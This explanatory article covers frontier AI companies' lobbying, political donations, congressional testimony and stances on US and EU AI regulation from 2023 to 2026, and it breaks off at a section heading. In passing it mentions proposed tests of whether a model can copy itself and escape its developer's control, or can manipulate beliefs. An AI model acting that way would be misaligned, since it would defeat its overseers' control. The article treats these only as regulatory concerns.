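# Frontier AI developers' lobbying, political spending and public calls for regulation

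## How AI companies influence law, and how it can be traced

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models, and legislators in the United States and Europe have been deciding since 2022 what rules those companies should follow. The companies' executives testify, their lawyers send letters and draft clauses, their lobbyists meet legislators, and some of their money goes into elections. Several of the same executives have also said in public that the technology could be catastrophic and that governments should oversee it. Much of the companies' work on legislation happens in private, so anyone comparing those warnings with the companies' conduct needs to know which activities leave a public trace.

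### The companies and their warnings

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though each law sets its own threshold. Five American companies matter most. OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, released ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival. Google develops its Gemini models at Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis runs. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has let the public download many of its models. Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX (Campaign Legal Center, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026).

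Four other firms appear in some of the disputes. Microsoft sells AI through its software and cloud services and is a major investor in OpenAI. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train their models. Mistral is a French developer. Andreessen Horowitz is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm with large stakes in AI companies.

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Published on 30 May 2023, it called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" and ranked that task with preventing pandemics and nuclear war, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories on the center's *Statement on AI Risk* include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis; Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz; and two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and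 Tony Wu. The organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The announcement *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* pointed out that Meta's executives had not signed.

The sentence commits its signers to less than people often assume. It names no law, regulator or deadline, and doesn't estimate how likely extinction is. The signers signed as individuals, and their companies did not formally adopt the text. A signer can therefore oppose a particular safety bill as badly drafted or aimed at the wrong risk without contradicting the sentence, but can't easily argue that extreme risk is a fantasy and lawmakers should ignore it.

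### The channels, and what each one reveals

Most information about industry influence is not public, so *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) relied on 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and think tank experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The experts named direct advocacy as an important channel in 13 interviews and agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, in 15. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news coverage instead, so it could identify only influence that journalists had already uncovered. It found 27 patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

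Testimony is the most open channel. An executive speaks before a legislative committee, members ask questions, and the exchange goes into the record. Because anyone can read that record, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), the federal lobbying statute, does not count testimony as a lobbying contact. It also excludes speeches, published articles and written comments in public proceedings. Testimony is limited as evidence because witnesses tend to discuss general principles, while disputes over legislation are mostly about specific clauses.

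Letters on bills can be linked more closely to specific clauses. In some state legislatures, staff write an analysis before each major vote that lists supporters and opponents and summarizes their arguments. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses these analyses to follow one state bill on disclosing the data behind AI systems. Opponents first objected that the bill's terms were vague, that compliance might not be technically feasible and that it threatened trade secrets. Committee amendments then narrowed the definition of AI and replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". In the second chamber, a larger group of opponents complained that the bill ignored levels of risk and still defined AI too broadly, and floor amendments limited it to generative AI, which produces text or images. Readers can match objections to amendments in this case, but Congress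 has no routine equivalent of these analyses, and the public often sees a company's letter to Congress only if the company or the recipient releases it.

Private meetings and draft text leave much less evidence. If a company emails a proposed clause to a senator's aide, federal law counts the email as a lobbying contact, but neither side has to publish the clause. The law also exempts written information that an official has requested on a specific point, so an aide who asks a developer how a provision would work can get a written answer that doesn't count as a contact. Wei and colleagues write that companies which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. They cite press reports for this claim, which a comparison of companies' words and conduct has to test, not assume. Some governments publish more. The European Commission registers its senior members' meetings,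 though a list of meetings doesn't show what anyone asked for. One of the interviewees put industry's share of the registered meetings on AI in 2023 at 77 percent.

Under federal law, lobbying means contacting covered officials on a client's behalf about legislation, rules, policies, contracts or nominations, together with the research and planning behind those contacts. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one such contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) shows how a firm can lobby for a client without registering. If one lawyer contacts officials but spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, and a colleague spends 25 percent but contacts no officials, neither is a lobbyist and the firm need not register for that client, regardless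 of its fee.

Once registered, a company with its own lobbyists must file a lobbying disclosure every quarter. It contains:

- a good-faith estimate of total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000;
- the issues on which its lobbyists worked, with bill numbers where there are any;
- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies they contacted;
- the names of its in-house lobbyists and, for new ones, any "covered" government posts they held in the previous 20 years, which include even junior jobs on the staff of a member of Congress or a committee, but only certain executive branch positions.

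The lobbying disclosure form does not require a company to state its position on a bill or name the officials its lobbyists met. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives a typical example. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Such a list does not show whether the company wanted export controls tighter or looser.

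The totals have gaps as well. Companies must count the cost of a chief executive's trip to Washington to lobby an official, but they don't have to name the executive on the form unless lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the job. The standard method excludes state lobbying, for which states keep their own registers. It also excludes grassroots lobbying, such as advertisements urging citizens to call their representatives, which is generally unregulated according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*. Companies may instead use the tax code's definition, which includes both but covers fewer executive branch officials, so two companies' totals may not cover the same activities.

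A trade association lobbies in its own name for the companies in an industry that fund it. Under the statute, the client is the association rather than its members. The association need not name a member in its filing if that member only pays dues and attends general meetings. It must normally name a member that pays more than $5,000 in a quarter toward the lobbying and helps plan it, but it can usually meet this requirement by pointing to a membership list on its website. The member's own report must include the share of its dues that paid for lobbying, but only as part of the total. One expert told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two others thought larger companies may have more control over associations' decisions. Public records rarely show whether a particular member pushed for the association's position, accepted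 it or argued against it.

Different laws govern election spending. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates but may not give to those candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that two 2010 court rulings, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, made these committees possible. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, and their advertisements are public. However, campaigns can get around the ban on coordination. Campaign Legal Center (2023), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, describes "redboxing", in which a campaign posts its plans and goals on a website where a friendly super PAC can read them.

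A dark money group is a nonprofit or company that spends on politics without having to name its donors. Many are social welfare groups or business leagues under the tax code, and trade associations can also be dark money groups. Election law requires such nonprofits to disclose certain contributors when they buy advertisements for or against a candidate, but the sources of most of their income remain undisclosed. If a dark money group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the group, but the original donors may remain unknown.

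Enforcement has been weak too. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Federal Election Commission cannot hold hearings, make rules or enforce the law without a quorum of four members, although the law stays in effect. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (30 April 2026), the commission's chair, Shana Broussard, urged the Senate to act on two nominees. The backlog had reached at least 195 enforcement matters by early March, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*.

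### How a bill becomes law, and what can override it

In most states, a bill starts in one chamber of the legislature, goes to one or more committees, and needs a majority on the floor before the other chamber repeats the process. Members can amend it at nearly every stage, but both chambers must pass the same text. The governor then signs or vetoes it. Legislatures can override a veto, usually by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they seldom do, so companies that fail to stop a bill in the legislature can still lobby the governor to veto it.

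Congress works in much the same way, with the president taking the governor's role and a two-thirds vote of both chambers needed to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so few controversial measures pass on their own. Their sponsors try to attach them to a bill Congress is bound to pass, such as the annual defense bill. A president can also issue an executive order, which directs federal agencies but is not a statute.

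The difference matters because of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority in a conflict, but Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) stresses that this holds only if the federal law is valid. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that courts can also infer preemption where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room to regulate, where nobody could obey both laws at once, or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

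How much power preemption takes from states depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling forbids them to go further. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may set stricter water standards than the federal ones. If a federal law gave AI developers thirty days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would survive only if the federal rule were a floor. Drafters can refine either kind. Duke University (2022) lists clauses that keep the right to sue under state law and sunset clauses that automatically repeal a provision after a set time. In the AI debates, a moratorium is a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a fixed number of years, and it can remove state rules without putting any federal rule in their place. When a company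 calls for "a federal standard", readers therefore cannot tell from that phrase alone whether it wants more regulation or less.

### Comparing words with conduct

A fair comparison needs the same five facts for every company and every measure:

1. what the company or its leaders had said about the risk in question, and when;
2. what the measure would have required, in the version then before lawmakers;
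3. what the company asked for in writing;
4. what happened to the text and to the vote;
5. how strong the evidence is for each of these.

Bills change so much that a company's letter criticizing the April text is poor evidence of what it thought of the August text.

Companies take four broad positions on bills, and both critics and defenders tend to confuse them. A company opposes a bill when it asks legislators to reject it or a governor to veto it. A company may instead seek amendments, and these differ greatly in substance. Asking to clarify a definition is very different from asking to delete the bill's main duty, even if the company praises the bill's aims in both cases. A company that takes no public position may be indifferent, divided internally or letting a trade association speak for it, so without further evidence its silence counts as neither support nor opposition. A company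 supports a bill when it publicly endorses an identifiable text, and this is more significant while the outcome is in doubt than after the votes are certain. One company can hold several of these positions in turn on the same bill.

Signed letters, testimony and published draft text are the best evidence of what a company wanted, followed by on-the-record statements to reporters. Accounts from unnamed sources can be accurate, but outsiders can't check them, and they are stronger evidence when a leaked document supports them. A lobbying disclosure proves that a company worked on an issue but doesn't show which side it took. Joining a trade association or giving to a super PAC shows that a company chose to fund a group with known aims, though the company may not hold every position the group takes.

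Showing that a company changed a law is harder than showing what it wanted. Legislators hear from many parties and have their own views, so an amendment that follows a company's letter may have had another cause. The case is stronger if the new wording matches the company's, if few others asked for it, or if a sponsor or governor gives the company's argument as the reason. Even then, influence is not the same as regulatory capture, in which policy serves the industry at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues point out that regulators need technical knowledge that companies have, and a company's amendment sometimes makes a bad clause workable.

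## From calls for licensing to the race with China and the second Trump administration

### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models, including OpenAI's. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the rush transcript that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*.

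Altman started cautiously. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, the written version of his statement, opened with the "tremendous possibilities" of safe AI, and aloud he said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements above some threshold of capability. He became more definite when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were in charge. Altman named three:

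1. a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away;
2. safety standards built around dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control;
3. independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what kind of license could cover such a broad technology, Altman replied that he wanted licensing for AI approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, not for what models could do in 2023. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest to write, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs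 or help create new biological agents. Under his proposal, smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects, which publish software for anyone to use and modify, would face lighter rules.

That exemption only partly answers the suspicion that OpenAI wanted licenses to keep competitors out. A startup with weak models would not have had to deal with the agency, but it would have needed a license at about the point where it began to threaten OpenAI.

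Altman also wanted international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could use its power over the supply of AI chips to get other countries to join. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The senators leaned toward Altman's view. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, argued for a licensing agency and seemed baffled that IBM did not want one.

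### Where the other companies stood

Microsoft's position was closest to OpenAI's. In *Governing AI*, a policy paper of 25 May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a new agency and licenses for both highly capable models and the data centers that run them. In comments to the Commerce Department that June, Google argued against a single "Department of AI" and proposed a "hub-and-spoke" system in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, would advise the existing regulators of health, finance and other sectors.

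Meta's leaders doubted the risks cited to justify licensing. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed fears of extinction, and in July 2023 the company released its Llama 2 model for download. Releasing models this way fits badly with a license that an agency can withdraw, because nobody can recall a model once the public has copied it.

Anthropic shared OpenAI's alarm but made less specific requests. On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He asked for better security for chips and models, a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models, and money for NIST to develop the tests, because he thought the science of testing was immature.

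Of these companies, then, only OpenAI and Microsoft had clearly asked for licenses, and only they could later abandon the idea.

### The hearing of May 2025

Altman next testified in Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing whose title began "Winning the AI Race". Goldman (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. The chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened by praising the light regulation of the early internet and attacking President Biden's executive order on AI. He called support for government testing and guidance "paternalism" and said many in the industry had "foolishly" backed it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

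Cruz later asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). Smith, whose company had endorsed licenses two years earlier, agreed and warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels".

Lima-Strong called the session a "notable shift in posture" and summarized Altman as rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release. That summary slightly overstates his position. Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman boasted in his prepared statement of how hard OpenAI tests its own models. The words "heavy handed" also leave open the possibility that he would favor a lighter approval process. But his 2023 plan was itself a prior approval process, in which an agency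 would issue licenses and a model would have to pass tests before anyone could deploy it. He did not mention that plan, or offer a lighter version, when Cruz invited him to condemn prior government approval in general.

Altman supported some regulation. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. "I think some policy is good," he told Schatz, but he feared it could go too far. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar that regulation should vary with risk. He was the least enthusiastic witness about technical standards. Asked whether the country needed NIST to set them, Smith and the chief executives of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave said yes, while Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

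His forecast makes the change harder to explain. In 2023 he had argued for licenses on the grounds that AGI was approaching. In his prepared statement for the 2025 hearing, he said OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which means by January 2029. By his earlier reasoning, a licensing agency had become more urgent, yet he asked for no safety regulation in the statement. He described safety as something OpenAI was already taking care of, and said American-led AI must prevail over authoritarian AI.

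### What changed before the election

The dates only partly support the suspicion that Altman changed his message because Donald Trump won the November 2024 election.

Some of the 2025 language had already appeared in 2023, when Altman told the Judiciary subcommittee that AI must develop with democratic values and that this made American leadership "critical". He gave the idea far more weight in a *Washington Post* opinion article titled "Who will control the future of AI?", published on 25 July 2024, more than three months before the election. He described a choice between a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, and said there was no third option. He asked for better security at AI companies, much more infrastructure, a diplomatic policy for AI that covered export controls, and new international institutions, but his requests no longer included a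 domestic licensing agency. The following month OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government.

Anthropic's language was also changing. In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which urged democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI and use it to set terms for everyone else. On 31 October, days before the presidential election, the company's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within about eighteen months. It recommended making developers publish their safety policies but did not ask for licenses. Amodei supported both racing China and regulating AI, while Altman was starting to cite the race as a reason for caution about regulation.

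The open hostility to oversight came after the election. On the day he took office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had made developers report on their largest training runs. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The companies addressed their next major policy statements to the Trump administration.

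### The submissions to the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan. The White House asked the public to submit ideas by mid-March on how to sustain American dominance in AI and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all replied.

| Company | Oversight of models | State AI laws | China and exports | Other main requests |
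|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary partnership with the federal government, with a single office as the contact point and liability protection for companies that join | Federal relief from them | Export rules that spread American AI among allies and discourage the use of Chinese technology | Fair-use protection for training on copyrighted works; faster construction of data centers and power supply |
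| Anthropic | Government capacity to test American and foreign models for national security risks; stronger security at AI companies | No request to override them | Tighter controls on chips | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027; better data on AI's economic effects |
| Google | Risk-based rules through existing agencies; limits on developers' liability when others misuse a model | Federal preemption of state rules for frontier models | Warning that chip rules could burden American cloud companies | Copyright exceptions for training; energy; research funding |
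| Meta | No special burdens on openly released models | Federal action against differing state rules | Openly released American models as the answer to Chinese ones | Confirmation that training on public data is fair use |

None of the four asked for a license. OpenAI still supported government testing, but no longer as a requirement. In 2023 Altman had described tests that a model must pass. In its March 2025 letter, OpenAI proposed voluntary cooperation, with relief from state law among the incentives for companies that took part.

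Anthropic listed government testing first and supported it with a forecast that systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Its position was close to what Amodei had told the Senate in 2023, but included more about power plants and chips. Google still favored relying on existing agencies, as it always had. Meta had never wanted special rules for powerful models, and could now argue that they would harm the national interest because restricting American open models would leave developers around the world to build on Chinese ones.

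The submissions are limited evidence of what the companies believed. The White House had asked how to win the AI race and which rules to remove, so a request for licensing would have been futile. The submissions show what each company thought it could get from this administration, which may be less than it wanted. But Anthropic answered the same notice without asking for relief from state laws, so the notice did not force the other companies to ask for it.

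### Gifts and Stargate

By then several of the companies had given money to the new president's inauguration. Meta, Google and Microsoft each announced gifts of $1 million, and the inaugural committee's later filing listed one from Nvidia. Altman gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic announced no gift. Musk, who owned xAI, had already spent more than $250 million on the election.

Donations to Trump's inauguration may well have bought AI companies access and goodwill, but they are a poor explanation for the first policy frontier developers received, the end of Biden's executive order. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, months before the donations. Campaign Legal Center describes the inaugural fundraising as "an open invitation for corporate bribery" and claims that the AI industry's spending on the incoming administration brought clear returns in influence over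 policy. It points out that Trump dropped the custom of limiting such donations. But the gifts were legal, the committee had to disclose them, and Microsoft and Google had given to earlier inaugurations too.

On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, OpenAI's Altman stood with Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion from private investors in American data centers. Altman had harshly criticized Trump in 2016, but he wrote that week that watching the president more carefully had changed his perspective. A project of that size needs permits and electricity, which gives a company good reason to avoid a quarrel with the administration over safety law. At the 2025 hearing, Altman used Stargate as his main example of what the country should encourage.

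### David Sacks and Anthropic

Anthropic got on worse with the White House. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that even people who were optimistic about technology should be afraid of the AI systems they were building. David Sacks, a venture investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on the social network X. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups.

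Sacks argued that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, which frightens legislators into writing complicated rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Amodei answered in a public statement on 21 October. He stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, including much of the Action Plan, and mentioned the company's work for the Defense Department. He wrote that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that the California transparency law Anthropic had supported exempts developers with annual revenue under $500 million.

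The revenue exemption answers the complaint about startups well, because exempt companies bear none of the law's costs. Anthropic could still profit from regulation in other ways. It sells itself as the careful developer, which helps it if customers and lawmakers value care, and strict rules may cost it less than they cost its large rivals. These benefits would give Anthropic a motive to exaggerate, but Sacks offered no document or event showing that it had invented or inflated its warnings to get them. Its leaders had voiced the same fears since 2023, when the company was far smaller.

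### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department became a test of how much a frontier developer would give up to keep the administration's favor. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the chronology that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes from a later court opinion.

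Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk. The government normally reserves that authority for foreign adversaries, and the decision endangered a $200 million contract, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Altman said that agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

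Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as writing that the law does not support the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing with it. In August she ruled for Anthropic outright, finding that officials had punished it mainly for criticizing the administration.

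In Washington, by contrast, a federal appeals court panel upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges took seriously Hegseth's fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. Anthropic held that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

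The designation had practical effects regardless of the court rulings. In June, a Pentagon official said the department's move away from Anthropic's technology was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. After Lin's August ruling, the same official insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. It has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed decisions that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

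The episode is unusually good evidence about whether Anthropic's conduct matches its words. The company had stated two limits, the customer demanded that it drop them, and it refused despite serious and visible consequences. The episode is weaker evidence about the company's stance on legislation, because refusing certain uses of its own product is different from asking Congress to bind every developer, and neither limit concerned the risk of extinction.

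### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's owner) in signing a voluntary accord with Trump on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external auditors, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

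The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six signatories. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. There is no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for the companies' controls and reviews by their boards will follow in January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on standards for the controls those auditors may have to check.

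The accord's promise of outside audits, the third item on Altman's 2023 list, is a real change for Meta, which had resisted special scrutiny of powerful models. The accord leaves out the rest of the list. No agency issues or withdraws licenses, and models don't have to pass a test before going on the market. The accord is closer to the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made to the Biden White House in July 2023, which already included outside testing before release. The new promises are easier to check because they set dates and give company boards a role.

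### Did the companies follow power or learn from experience?

Critics see the change since 2023 as deference to whoever is in power. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, compared Altman's two testimonies and asked what had changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". The two hearings fit that explanation well. Altman proposed an agency in 2023, when senators of both parties wanted one, and called the idea disastrous in 2025, when the chairman despised it. If he adjusts to his audience, his earlier support for regulation deserves as much suspicion as his later opposition.

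Altman told Schatz that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". Evidence supports the part of this explanation that concerns China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and at the hearing Altman put the American lead at "not a huge amount of time". A six-month approval process would matter very little to a country with a three-year lead, but it could eliminate a six-month lead. For this reason, a person could honestly have supported licenses in 2023 and opposed them in 2025.

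The part about the burden of regulation is weaker. The United States had never licensed AI models, so nobody had seen how much of a burden licensing would be. When Cruz gave him the chance to explain the harm, Altman talked about access to training data, chips and infrastructure, but a safety test before release would not take away any of these. He also did not say that the dangers he described in 2023 had shrunk. With a rival close behind, there is more to lose by being cautious, but a model that can help create a biological agent is no less dangerous. Altman had also known about the rivalry in 2023, when Graham raised China and he answered that the world needed some set of controls with global effect.

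Neither account fits every company. Google and Meta had little to reverse. Anthropic adopted much of the language of the race and praised parts of the administration's program, but it kept asking for government testing and refused the Pentagon's terms even though accepting them would have been much better for its business. OpenAI's retreat from licensing had begun by July 2024, when nobody knew who would win the election, so Trump's victory can't have started it, but it made it politically safe to take that position in front of the Senate. In 2026, with the same president in office and China still competing, several developers went back to asking for binding federal rules, which is hard to explain if the companies had simply submitted to Trump or had learned that such rules were too dangerous.

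## The EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose models

When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, the European Union had been working on a binding AI law for two years, and OpenAI had already lobbied on it. Companies in Brussels were arguing over specific clauses, and journalists and campaigners have since obtained some of the companies' papers through freedom of information requests.

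### A law about uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each wrote its own version, and the three institutions then negotiated a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

The 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few and add no requirements for most others, such as spam filtering. "High-risk" uses in fields such as hiring, education and policing would face strict duties. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, would need documentation and human oversight.

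This design did not fit general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and its developer doesn't know in advance how it will be used. Legislators could treat every such model as high-risk, which would burden many harmless uses. Or they could regulate only the company that applies the model to a risky task, although that company may know little about how the developer trained and tested it.

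The large developers wanted the second option. Microsoft and other signatories argued in a 2022 industry letter, quoted by TIME, that developers could not "exhaustively guess" what others would build on their software. That is true, but only the developer can change the training data or test the model for dangerous abilities before release.

ChatGPT's success made it urgent to decide how the Act should treat general-purpose models. In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. By June Parliament had chosen a narrower approach, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Parliament's text created separate duties for developers of "foundation models", meaning models that are trained on broad data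 and that others can adapt to many tasks. These developers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data.

### OpenAI's 2022 paper

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper on the draft Act. Perrigo (2023) made the paper public the following June in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The paper's main requests can be compared with the text that Parliament had just approved.

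| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default | No such default; a shorter list of duties for foundation models |
| Drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if its output could pass for human work | Amendment absent |
| Exclude minor help in hiring and teaching, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exemption for systems that have no material effect on decisions |
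| Let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first | Perrigo reports no matching change |

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Three matches are a lot, but they don't show that OpenAI caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had also made the first request, and many other companies wanted a looser definition of high-risk uses. Some members of Parliament already shared these concerns. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that the March proposal would cover activities that "are not risky at all". OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its comments, and Perrigo names no legislator who acted on them. Parliament also added duties for foundation models that were not in the draft OpenAI had commented on.

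The paper is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted. It doesn't flatly contradict Altman's later testimony, because he asked senators to license systems far more capable than GPT-3. But in the paper OpenAI described its own precautions at length, called them "industry-leading", and complained that the draft might still put all its general-purpose systems in the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read this as "trust us to self-regulate". A Commission source said OpenAI's staff did not tell officials at a meeting that June what good regulation would look like. The company endorsed one duty, labeling AI-generated content, but otherwise mostly asked for fewer binding rules. It offered nothing like the plan Altman put to the Senate eight months later.

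### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

Later in May 2023, on a tour of world capitals where he repeatedly called for global regulation, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

Altman's remark was mild if read literally, since a company that can't obey a law has to leave the market. But legislators could reasonably take it as pressure, because Parliament was about to vote. If he meant it as a threat, it achieved little: Parliament approved the duties for foundation models about three weeks later, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported making those models a separate category.

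### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

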